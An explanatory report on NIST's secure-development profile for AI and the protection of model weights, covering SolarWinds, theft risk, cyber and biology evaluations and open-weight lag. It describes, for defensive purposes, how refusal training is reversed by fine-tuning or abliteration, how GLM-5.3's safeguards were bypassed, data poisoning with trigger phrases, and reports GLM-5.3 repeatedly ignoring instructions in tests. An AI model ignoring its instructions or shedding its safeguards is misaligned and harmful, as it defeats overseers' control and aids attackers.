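# Secure software frameworks for dual-use foundation models and the protection of model weights

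## What model weights are and what supply-chain security offers them

A secure software framework is a list of practices for building software with fewer exploitable flaws and protecting it from tampering before it reaches its users. Since 2023, governments and industry groups have adapted such frameworks to AI models, especially dual-use foundation models, which are broadly trained models that are, or could easily become, highly capable at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. The central document is *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the federal government's technical guidance on computer security. It adds recommendations for AI to NIST's general list of practices, the Secure Software Development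 Framework (SSDF). NIST calls such an adaptation a profile.

Other groups have built tools for signing models and recording their origin, and the research organisation RAND has defined security levels for guarding models against theft. Most of this work concerns the model's weights.

### Weights and how training produces them

To run a language model, a program converts the input text into numbers, combines them with stored numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text. The stored numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. The NIST profile's glossary defines a weight as a numerical parameter that "helps determine the model's outputs in response to inputs". The program is fairly short, and much of its design is public knowledge. Two models of the same design differ only in their weights, so anyone with the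 weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

Nobody writes weights by hand. Training starts from random values. The training software shows the model a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the words that really came next, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss *L*. It then works out, for each weight *w*, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

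*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The software repeats this step for an enormous number of batches, which takes thousands of chips weeks or months for the largest models. Developers then fine-tune the model, using much the same procedure on smaller, chosen sets of examples. When they stop, the weights stay fixed and they save them to files.

The size of those files is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. Developers often round weights to one byte, which reduces the same model to 1 terabyte but loses some accuracy. A model with 20 billion parameters at two bytes each needs only 40 gigabytes. The 2-terabyte model fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in about four and a half hours. The 40-gigabyte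 model would take a little over five minutes.

### SolarWinds and the rise of the SSDF

The software supply chain is everything used to make and deliver software: code, libraries, tools, build machines and distribution sites. An attacker can get into many well-defended networks by breaking into one of their suppliers and adding malicious code to the software it delivers. The best-known case is the attack on SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software many federal agencies used to monitor their networks. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes how the attack unfolded.

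The Russian Foreign Intelligence Service entered SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019. Starting in February 2020, it inserted a backdoor, a hidden means of remote access, into a file distributed with Orion's regular updates between late March and early June. The file did nothing on a customer's machine for about two weeks, then gathered information about the system and contacted the attackers' servers. The attackers then chose which victims to pursue. A security firm found the first evidence in November 2020. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the altered update and that the attackers compromised fewer than 100. The victims were valuable targets and included nine federal agencies.

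The attackers planted a program in the automated system that compiles SolarWinds's Orion software, and it inserted the malicious code into each build as it ran. They had rehearsed this in October 2019. SolarWinds found that they never modified its source code, so an engineer reviewing the source would have seen nothing wrong. Microsoft concluded that the insertion probably came before SolarWinds digitally signed the finished files. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, records that the backdoor carried the company's legitimate signature, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid.

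NIST published the first version of the SSDF as a white paper in April 2020, months before anyone outside the operation knew of the SolarWinds attack. The response to the attack turned the framework from advice into a condition of federal purchasing. In May 2021 President Biden issued *Executive Order 14028* (2021), which GAO says the attack prompted "in part". It required NIST to issue guidance on secure build environments, the origin of software components and ways for producers to vouch for their practices. Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson (2022) then revised the framework in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*. NIST's project web page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, lists four groups of practices: preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities.

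NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) came into wide use through a White House memorandum. As director of the White House budget office, Young (2022) told agencies in *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* to use only software whose producers could declare that they followed NIST's practices. Producers who could not declare this for every practice had to document how they were reducing the risk and submit a plan to fix it. This gave any company with federal customers a reason to learn the framework. Vought (2026) ended the mandate in January 2026 with *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, which stressed each agency head's responsibility for the software on the agency's network. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes his complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes".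 The SSDF remains in place, and Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) have published a draft of its next version, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*.

### Hashes, signatures, provenance and bills of materials

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The common function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single bit of the file gives a very different result. A recipient who knows the correct hash can check a 2-terabyte file by computing its hash and comparing 64 hexadecimal characters.

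Checking a file against its published hash works only if the hash comes from a trustworthy source, since an attacker who can replace a file on a website can usually replace the hash printed next to it. With a digital signature, the publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether the file has changed since. A signature doesn't show that the signer knew what was in the file. SolarWinds unknowingly signed software updates that contained malicious code and distributed them to its customers.

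Provenance is the record of where a thing came from and how it was made. For a program, the record covers the source code, the compiler and the build machine, and for a model it covers the data, the training code and any earlier model the developers started from.

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components, which Biden's order compares to the list of ingredients on food packaging. It is useful when someone reports a flaw in a library, because an operator can search the lists for that library and quickly find which systems are at risk.

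### How far a weight file resembles compiled software

Much of this also applies to weights. A weight file, like a compiled program, is a large binary file that an automated process produces from inputs people choose. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine-learning files, describes a model supply chain that runs from collecting and preparing data through training and evaluation to deployment. The sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) compares the resulting ecosystem to the one for software packages, where developers constantly build on one another's work.

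Attacks on the software supply chain also have close counterparts for models. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) describe attackers who swap a model for malware, and models produced with a vulnerable training framework or poisoned data. They note that some of these risks have already led to real attacks. Hashing and signing can help against these risks without any change in principle, because a hash function processes bytes the same way whether they encode instructions or weights.

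Model weights are less like ordinary software when the question is whether the file was sound to begin with. As part of its repair, SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments with separate credentials and compares the results, so an attacker would have to corrupt all three in the same way. This is practical because compiling a program takes little computation and, with some care, is repeatable. The equivalent for a model would be to train it three times, which is too expensive to be a routine check on a large model. The three sets of weights would normally differ anyway, because chips working in parallel add numbers in varying order and tiny rounding differences grow over a long run. A developer who suspects tampering during training therefore has no independent copy to compare against.

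Reading the file does not help much either. Source code sets out a program's steps in a language people can read, and a specialist can trace even a compiled program instruction by instruction, but a single weight has no such meaning. Researchers can test a model's behaviour and learn something about how it works internally, but no method shows them everything the model would do, including how it would respond to a rare trigger that no one has tested. Booth and colleagues concede in the profile that some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly.

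Changes to weights are also harder to judge than changes to code. A programmer fixes a flaw by editing a few lines, which a colleague can review, but the developer of a flawed model may have to retrain it. The profile tells organisations to account for the time and expense of rebuilding when they plan a response. Fine-tuning may alter only some of the weights, or add a small new set and leave the originals unchanged. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) therefore argues that signing schemes should measure and re-sign the changed part without re-verifying the whole model. A new hash shows that the model changed, but not whether the change was a harmless adjustment or a planted backdoor.

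Booth and colleagues locate the difficulty in the same place. They write that the usual methods for tracking versions and origins suit the source code that defines a model's architecture, but the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, where "limitations in tracking all aspects of collection, processing, and training arise". They advise organisations to apply secure practices fully where they can, to go as far as possible elsewhere, and to document what remains uncovered. A developer can therefore follow the profile conscientiously and still be unable to account for the complete history of its weights.

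### Integrity and confidentiality

SolarWinds' customers needed integrity, the assurance that nobody had altered the software without permission, and anyone who downloads a model needs the same. The owner of a closed model, one whose weights stay inside the company, also needs confidentiality, the assurance that nobody has read or copied the weights without permission.

A developer can protect the integrity of model weights without protecting their confidentiality, and vice versa. A stolen weight file is identical to the original, so its hash matches and its signature is valid. The thief can even use the hash to confirm that the file was copied intact. Conversely, a company can encrypt a model perfectly and guard every copy, but the model will still misbehave if someone poisoned its training data. The owner can replace a damaged file with a clean copy but cannot recall a stolen one.

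The SolarWinds intruders altered the company's Orion software and seem to have stolen source code too. They created and moved files that SolarWinds believes contained source code, though the company could not determine the contents. The altered updates understandably got most of the attention, since they gave the intruders a way into government networks. For a closed model, theft could easily be worse than tampering. Stolen source code helps an attacker look for flaws in a product that customers already have, whereas stolen weights give the thief a working model without having to train one.

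Software supply-chain security developed around products that vendors ship to customers, so it has more to offer on integrity than on confidentiality. The NIST profile says developers should continuously monitor the integrity of all weights, and their confidentiality "for closed models only". The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, so they are not confidential, but users still need to know that they have the genuine file. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that participants at an industry meeting in September 2024 raised confirming that a downloaded model is authentic and preventing unauthorized access to models as separate open problems.

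In a single recommendation Booth and colleagues list five extra measures for weights. Sorted by aim, they look like this:

| Measure | Effect on integrity | Effect on confidentiality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cryptographic hash | Reveals any change to the file | None |
| Digital signature | Reveals any change and identifies the signer | None |
| Encryption | Some methods also reveal changes | Makes a copied file useless without the key |
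| Multi-party authorization (several people must approve an action) | One insider cannot replace the weights alone | One insider cannot export the weights alone |
| Air-gapped environment (machines with no outside connection) | Blocks tampering over the network | Blocks copying over the network |

### What counts as a dual-use foundation model

How much a theft matters to people other than the owner depends on what the model can do. The official definition comes from Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The NIST profile still reproduces it in its glossary. Under that definition a dual-use foundation model

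- has had its training on "broad data";
- "generally uses self-supervision", meaning that the data supply their own right answers, as when the model predicts the next word of an existing text;
- "contains at least tens of billions of parameters";
- is useful across a wide range of contexts; and
- shows, or would show after easy modification, "high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously endanger security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

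The definition lists three example dangers. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable "powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets. Or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The list begins with "such as by", so other serious risks also count.

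The size criterion is easy to apply but is only a rough guide to danger. At two bytes per parameter, a model of 20 billion parameters fits on a cheap memory stick, and a smaller model with the same dangerous ability would fall outside the definition. The ability criterion is hard to apply because the definition doesn't name a test or score that would count as high performance.

Under the last sentence of the definition, a model still qualifies even if its developer gives it to users with technical protections against dangerous uses. This fits the definition's emphasis on easy modification. It also matters for stolen weights, because anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and train it further to weaken its refusals.

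## The dual-use harms in question and what stolen weights add to them

How much harm a stolen model can do depends on its capabilities. The 2026 evidence on the three dangers in the definition is strong for offensive cyber operations, mixed for biological weapons and thin for the evasion of human control.

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

The best public evidence on biology is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The five tasks together modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to handle a pipette, keep cells alive in culture, assemble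 DNA, produce a virus of a type that laboratories commonly use to carry genes, and measure RNA. The researchers told them the goal of each task but gave them no protocol, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need.

Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI models, while the other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the companies' safety classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers, so the trial was closer to the situation of someone who had stolen the weights than to that of a customer.

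The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production). Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not significant, nor was it for any single task. The closest was cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group (*P* = 0.059). Members of the AI group also tended to get further before they stopped, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The models did badly at DNA assembly, often giving wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

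The trial had only nine successes, so it had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks and estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This is fairly good evidence against a large effect for novices using mid-2025 models. It is much weaker evidence about a group that already includes a trained virologist, or about the models of late 2026.

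Anthropic treats its newer models with more caution than the trial alone would suggest. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety report released with the model in September 2026), the company treats the model as having reached the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold concerns help with known kinds of weapons, while the higher concerns novel ones. This is weaker evidence than a trial because a company can apply a threshold as a precaution, but it concerns a model more than a year newer. Neither source covers radiological or nuclear weapons, where obtaining the material is a large part of the difficulty.

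### Offensive cyber operations

Cyber ability is easier to measure, because testers can build a network and let a model attack it. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, did this in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with the strongest closed American models on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The best closed models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two most reliable finished the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once.

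The agencies also gave the models 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and asked for working exploits. The best closed models turned about 20 of them into exploits that let an attacker run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 produced none. For both tests the agencies switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the scores are closer to what a thief could do with the weights than to what a customer could do.

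The simulated network was an easy target in some ways. Nobody was defending it, the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, and its builders had made sure there was a path through it. The agencies conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone has given it a way in.

AI models can also write exploits for real software. Firefox's developers publish the source code of a security fix before the update reaches users, which gives attackers time to work out the flaw from the fix. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It produced working exploits for six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

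### Evasion of human control

The danger with weapons and hacking comes from a user's intentions, while the danger of a model evading human control comes from the model's own conduct. There is little public evidence of such evasion. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Ignoring an instruction is a minor escape from control, but it does not necessarily involve deception.

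Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company had assessed a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk", where alignment risk is roughly the risk that a model acts on harmful aims of its own. The company found no new properties of concern in Opus 5. These are a developer's assessments of its own models, and they depend partly on who is running them. A developer can watch for odd behaviour and shut the model down, but whoever runs a stolen copy may have no interest in doing either.

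### What a thief has that a paying user lacks

Suppose a customer of a closed model wants help breaking into a company's network. He opens an account, which the developer can suspend. His requests go to the developer's machines, so the developer can log them and look for suspicious patterns over days or across several accounts. A classifier may block a request before it reaches the model, or block the model's answer. If a request does reach the model, the model may refuse it because the developer trained it to. If he finds a trick that defeats all these defenses, the developer can learn from the logs how it works and block it for everyone, or withdraw the model.

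Someone who has copied the weights runs the model on their own machines. The developer cannot see their requests and has no account to suspend. Only the cost of computing limits how many requests they make.

The classifiers are separate programs that don't come with the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its strongest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes one model released in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. To the extent that those safeguards sit outside the weights, someone who stole the weights of either product would have the less restricted form.

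Training builds refusals into the weights, so a stolen copy retains them, but they offer little protection. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights. One method is to train the model further on examples in which it complies. Another, called abliteration, is to find the internal signal that accompanies a refusal and edit the weights to suppress it.

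Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the same control over it as a thief has over stolen weights, so these models give some idea of how much protection the remaining safeguards offer. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded an earlier Z.ai model and ran it on its own servers. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that gave no reason for the request. CAISI calls these results a lower bound on misuse because its testers only used prompts and did not modify the weights. UK AISI sometimes met refusals from another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, and got past them by asking again.

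Anthropic compared the two kinds of release. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but the finding agrees with what the two government institutes saw in other open-weight models.

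The loss is also permanent. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release can add a safeguard for its customers, but it can't change or recall a stolen copy, and the thief can share any number of further copies. The thief does, however, miss out on the developer's later improvements and better models.

### What the thief still needs

The first requirement is hardware. For a model to run at a useful speed, nearly all of its weights must fit in the chips' own memory. An Nvidia H200 data-centre chip holds 141 gigabytes, so a 1-terabyte model needs at least eight of them working together. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented H200s and newer chips. A thief can rent chips too, but the cloud company may keep records of its customers.

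The running costs are modest. UK AISI estimated that one long attack on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Those figures use advertised prices from companies that spread the cost of their machines over many customers. A thief running one project on eight chips would probably pay more, but the cost would still be well within a criminal group's means. Hardware also becomes less of an obstacle as smaller models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the group's research, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer chips match the best models from a year earlier or less.

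The thief also needs a program that runs the weights. For an open-weight model, he can download one. A closed model's design may have unpublished features, and the thief would then have to steal the developer's code as well or reconstruct the missing parts.

Expertise is harder to steal than weights. Most participants in the biology trial failed even with a laboratory and leading models. An attacker with a working Firefox exploit still has to get victims to visit his web page and then find a use for the files he takes. Stolen weights are therefore most useful to people who already have the other things they need, such as a state's hackers or an established criminal group, and these people are also the most likely to be capable of the theft.

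### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

NIST addresses these harms in separate voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). The agency's AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, released the second draft in January 2025. The draft sets seven objectives for developers: to identify how people might misuse a model, plan how to manage that risk, protect the model from unauthorised access where necessary, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and disclose how they do all this.

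NIST places theft under the objective on unauthorised access, such as copying the weights, and distinguishes this from unauthorised use, such as tricking the model into helping with a crime. The developer first estimates how much misuse a theft would make possible, considering who might want the model, how skilled they are and whether an insider might help them. NIST suggests using compliance with the SSDF as one piece of evidence about how likely a break-in is, and recommends hiring testers to attempt one.

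The developer then applies security in proportion to the risk. NIST recommends protections against the removal of large amounts of data, tight limits on which employees can access the weights, and controls that require two people to act together. Its most demanding recommendation is that developers build a model that "relies on confidentiality to manage misuse risk" only once the risk of theft is sufficiently low. If a developer learns that the risk has risen, it should adjust or halt further development until the risk is under control. NIST does not define "sufficiently", so each company decides when it would have to stop.

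Booth and colleagues state that the NIST profile addresses only cybersecurity risk. A closed model that gives a paying customer accurate instructions for a weapon may have no cybersecurity flaw, since nobody has altered or stolen it. Under AI 800-1, the developer should have measured and prevented such output. Both documents apply to theft of the weights. A developer can use AI 800-1 to decide how much a theft would matter, and the profile to find practices that make one less likely.

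NIST has not finalized AI 800-1. The second draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), invited comments until 15 March 2025. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists no later step in its entry *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. Executive Order 14110, which had told NIST to write such guidelines, lapsed days after the second draft came out.

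### Open-weight models and the lag behind closed ones

NIST's draft tells developers to count only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools, including other models. This standard raises a serious objection to the claim that stolen weights add much risk. If anyone can download a model almost as good as the stolen one, the thief gains only a lead of some months before an equally good model is free to everyone.

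In October 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, illustrated the objection with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced it in April as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, and had given it only to selected defenders. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) repeats his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the model's weights had accidentally become public. He thought cyber incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends. He pointed out that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had since reached a similar level, and that more than a month later there was little public sign of much change.

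A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed within weeks. Lambert writes that he largely stands by the argument but is "nervous about it". He expects expensive changes in how people work with software, and is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for them.

Open release also brings benefits that theft does not. According to UK AISI, users can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own tasks, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work. Defenders also use these models, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during an intrusion in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic named Papadatos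 calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

The size of the lag depends on the ability and the test. UK AISI's July estimate for cyber was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) combined results from a range of cyber tests. The newest comparison, from December, is UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which covers three new simulated networks with stronger defences.

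| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Approximate lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
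| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber tests combined | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | Attacks on better-defended simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months |

Some of these figures may make open models look better than they are. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained on. CAISI saw a hint of the same pattern when GLM-5.2 scored well below Claude Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI had written.

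Even a four-month lag can mean a large difference in ability. In July, Kimi K3 produced no exploits of the most serious kind, while the best closed models produced about 20. The lag also gives defenders time to find flaws first. Fasano and colleagues report that those with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Those flaws still had to be fixed, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its limited release worked. But a thief who took the weights in April could have searched for the same flaws at the same time as the defenders.

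Secret theft is in one respect worse than open release, because only the thief gets the model. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, hospitals and banks could use it to look for their own weaknesses as soon as criminals could. A thief's victims would have no such chance to prepare, and might not know that anyone could attack them.

The published lags also start from the day a closed model comes out or its developer announces it, but a thief inside the company's network can take the model earlier. If he takes it three months before its release, and open models catch up five months after release, he has the model's capabilities eight months before they are openly available.

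The objection is much stronger for older models. Once open-weight models match a closed model, stealing the closed model's weights adds little danger, and its developer could reasonably spend its security budget on newer weights. That conclusion holds only for abilities that someone has compared. UK AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results, and a closed model that has fallen behind open-weight models at hacking could still be ahead of them in biology.

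## How NIST's secure development tasks were rewritten for AI models

NIST's draft guidance on misuse helps developers work out how bad the theft of a model would be, while its profile SP 800-218A covers the routine work that makes theft and tampering harder. Booth and colleagues wrote the profile as a supplement to version 1.1 of the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) and warn against using it without that document. They kept the SSDF's structure and nearly all its wording, added AI advice to most of its tasks, and wrote six new tasks.

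### How the profile is organised

The core of the profile is a twelve-page table, which follows the SSDF's four groups:

- Prepare the Organization (PO) deals with security requirements, staff roles, tools and the environments in which people develop software.
- Protect Software (PS) deals with storing code, releasing it and archiving it.
- Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) deals with design, coding, reused components and testing.
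- Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) deals with finding flaws after release, fixing them and learning from them.

Each group contains practices, and each practice contains tasks, which are the actions an organisation takes. For example, PS.1 is the first practice in the Protect Software group, and PS.1.3 is its third task. The table has 20 practices and 48 tasks, and 42 of the tasks come from the SSDF.

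Every task has a priority. High tasks are critically important to the security of AI model development compared with other tasks, Medium tasks directly support that security, and Low tasks are useful but generally no more important than most others. The SSDF has no such ranking, as Booth and colleagues note in their draft of version 1.2. The ranking is fairly blunt, because 21 of the 48 tasks are High, 22 are Medium and only 5 are Low. A small company that can't do everything still has 21 top priorities.

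The AI-specific advice appears as numbered items under the tasks. An item marked R is a recommendation, which the organisation should follow. An item marked C is a consideration, which it should consider following, and an item marked N is a note that only gives information. For example, PS.1.1.R4 is the fourth recommendation under task PS.1.1. Ten tasks have no items, and for those a developer just follows the SSDF.

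Booth and colleagues also changed the SSDF's own text in a few places. They extended practice PS.1 from protecting all forms of code to protecting "code and data". Under PW.2.1, the SSDF lets an organisation have its software design reviewed by an independent person, by automated checks, or by both, while the profile calls for both.

Booth and colleagues address three audiences: AI model producers, who develop their own generative AI or dual-use foundation models; AI system producers, who build software that uses such a model; and AI system acquirers, who obtain the resulting product or service. One company can easily fill two of these roles. When several companies share the work, the acquirer can agree with the others on which company is responsible for each task and how each will vouch for its part.

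### The six tasks that the SSDF lacked

The SSDF treats code as the main thing to protect, which makes sense for ordinary software because opening a document in a word processor doesn't change the program. But changing a model's training data does change the model, and Booth and colleagues describe this blurring of code and data as a challenge unique to AI. Five of their six new tasks concern data or weights.

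The exception is PO.5.3 (High), under which developers continuously monitor software behaviour in their development environments for suspicious activity. The monitoring should cover every component that hosts a model or related resources, such as its weights, its training data or the interfaces other programs use to reach it. The tools should raise an alert when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold that each organisation sets. In the SolarWinds attack, the attackers inserted their code while the build was running, so a review of the source code would not have found it, but monitoring the build machines might have. Monitoring matters even more for a large training run, because the developer cannot afford to repeat the run and compare the results.

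PS.1.2 (High) is about protecting data from unauthorised access and modification. It covers training and testing data, the smaller sets for fine-tuning, and "aligning data", which teach a model to behave as its developer wants. Developers should continuously monitor the integrity of all these data, and the confidentiality of any that are not public. Booth and colleagues also suggest keeping the data for later reference where feasible. This helps with task RV.3.1, in which developers look for the root cause of a flaw, because the cause of a model's misbehaviour may lie in the data.

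PS.1.3 (High) gives the same protection to weights and configuration parameters.

The other three tasks make up a new practice, PW.3, on checking data before use. Under PW.3.1 (High), developers look for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering. Poisoning means planting examples that teach the model something harmful, such as a hidden response to a trigger phrase. Developers should verify where the data came from, when that is known, and confirm that nobody has altered it. They should then choose suitable methods for analysing and cleaning the data, and the suggested methods range from anomaly detection to fact-checking. A person might also examine the data, but can read only a tiny sample of it for a large model.

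Bias and homogeneity belong in a document that addresses only cybersecurity because the stated aim of PW.3 is to keep out data likely to harm the model's cybersecurity, and uniform data can do that. A model trained to recognise malicious email using only English examples could miss an attack in Spanish.

Under PW.3.2 (Medium), developers track the provenance of all their data where it is known and document which data have no known origin. Booth and colleagues accept that verification is sometimes impossible, which is realistic because much training data comes from web pages whose authors nobody can identify. However, a developer can then complete the task by marking most of its data "unknown". The record would still be useful after an incident, because investigators would know where to look first.

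Under PW.3.3 (Medium), developers add adversarial samples (inputs designed to make a model fail) to the training and testing data. A model trained on these samples may resist similar attacks. The samples are also hazardous, so developers should test them and control their use. If they are mislabelled, they could teach the model the behaviour they were meant to prevent.

### What the profile recommends for weights

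Some of the strictest advice about model weights is under PS.1.1, although PS.1.3 is the task named after them. PS.1.1 is the SSDF's existing task on storing code according to the principle of least privilege, which gives each person, tool or service only the access it needs. Its first AI recommendation extends secure storage to models, weights, training pipelines and reward models, which don't all have to be stored in the same place.

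The second recommendation is to minimise direct access to models wherever people store or run them, and the fourth is to permit only indirect access to weights. Booth and colleagues don't define indirect access. The term most naturally means that a researcher sends a prompt or a training job to a service, which loads the weights and returns the result without the researcher opening the file. An attacker who steals the researcher's password can then use the model but still has to break the service to get the weights. The protection depends on what the service allows. A training job is itself a program, and if the service lets it read the weights and send data to any destination, the job can copy the weights out.

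A further item suggests that developers consider "preventing all human access to model weights". It is only a consideration, perhaps because somebody has to repair broken storage machines and recover the files. Another consideration is to require that all model development take place in environments the organisation has approved, which would stop a researcher from copying a half-trained model to a laptop to experiment.

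Developers should also store reward models separately from other models and data. A reward model scores the main model's answers during fine-tuning, and the training software adjusts the main model's weights to earn higher scores. Booth and colleagues give no reason for the separation, but at least two are plausible. An intruder who alters the reward model can corrupt the main model without direct access to its weights, because the developer's own training run will adjust them to fit the altered scores. Separate storage also means that an intruder who copies the main model does not automatically get the reward model too.

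PS.1.3 recommends that developers keep weights and configuration parameters separate from training and testing data, monitor the weights and parameters continuously, and apply least privilege to them during development. It also recommends that developers specify and implement extra protections in proportion to the risk, and gives five examples, including encryption, digital signatures and air-gapped machines.

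Multi-party authorization deals with insiders more directly than anything else on that list. It is weaker if colleagues approve each other's requests out of habit, and it fails if one administrator can switch off the approval system.

Booth and colleagues introduce the measures with "such as" and don't specify which ones a developer needs for integrity and which for confidentiality. The developer of a closed model could therefore add hashes and signatures and cite this recommendation without doing anything more to prevent theft. Only the phrase "risk-proportionate" rules this out, and the developer judges the risk.

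Two recommendations under PO.5.1, the task on separating and protecting environments, are also relevant to protecting weights. The first is that developers continuously monitor changes to models in the model registry, a company's internal catalogue of its models. The second is that they search each environment for plaintext secrets, such as passwords left readable in a script. Restricting who may open the weight store achieves little if other people can find its password in a shared folder.

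### What the priorities favour

Booth and colleagues rank protecting a developer's own weights above helping other people check them:

| What an organisation does | Task | Priority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protects weights from unauthorised access and modification | PS.1.3 | High |
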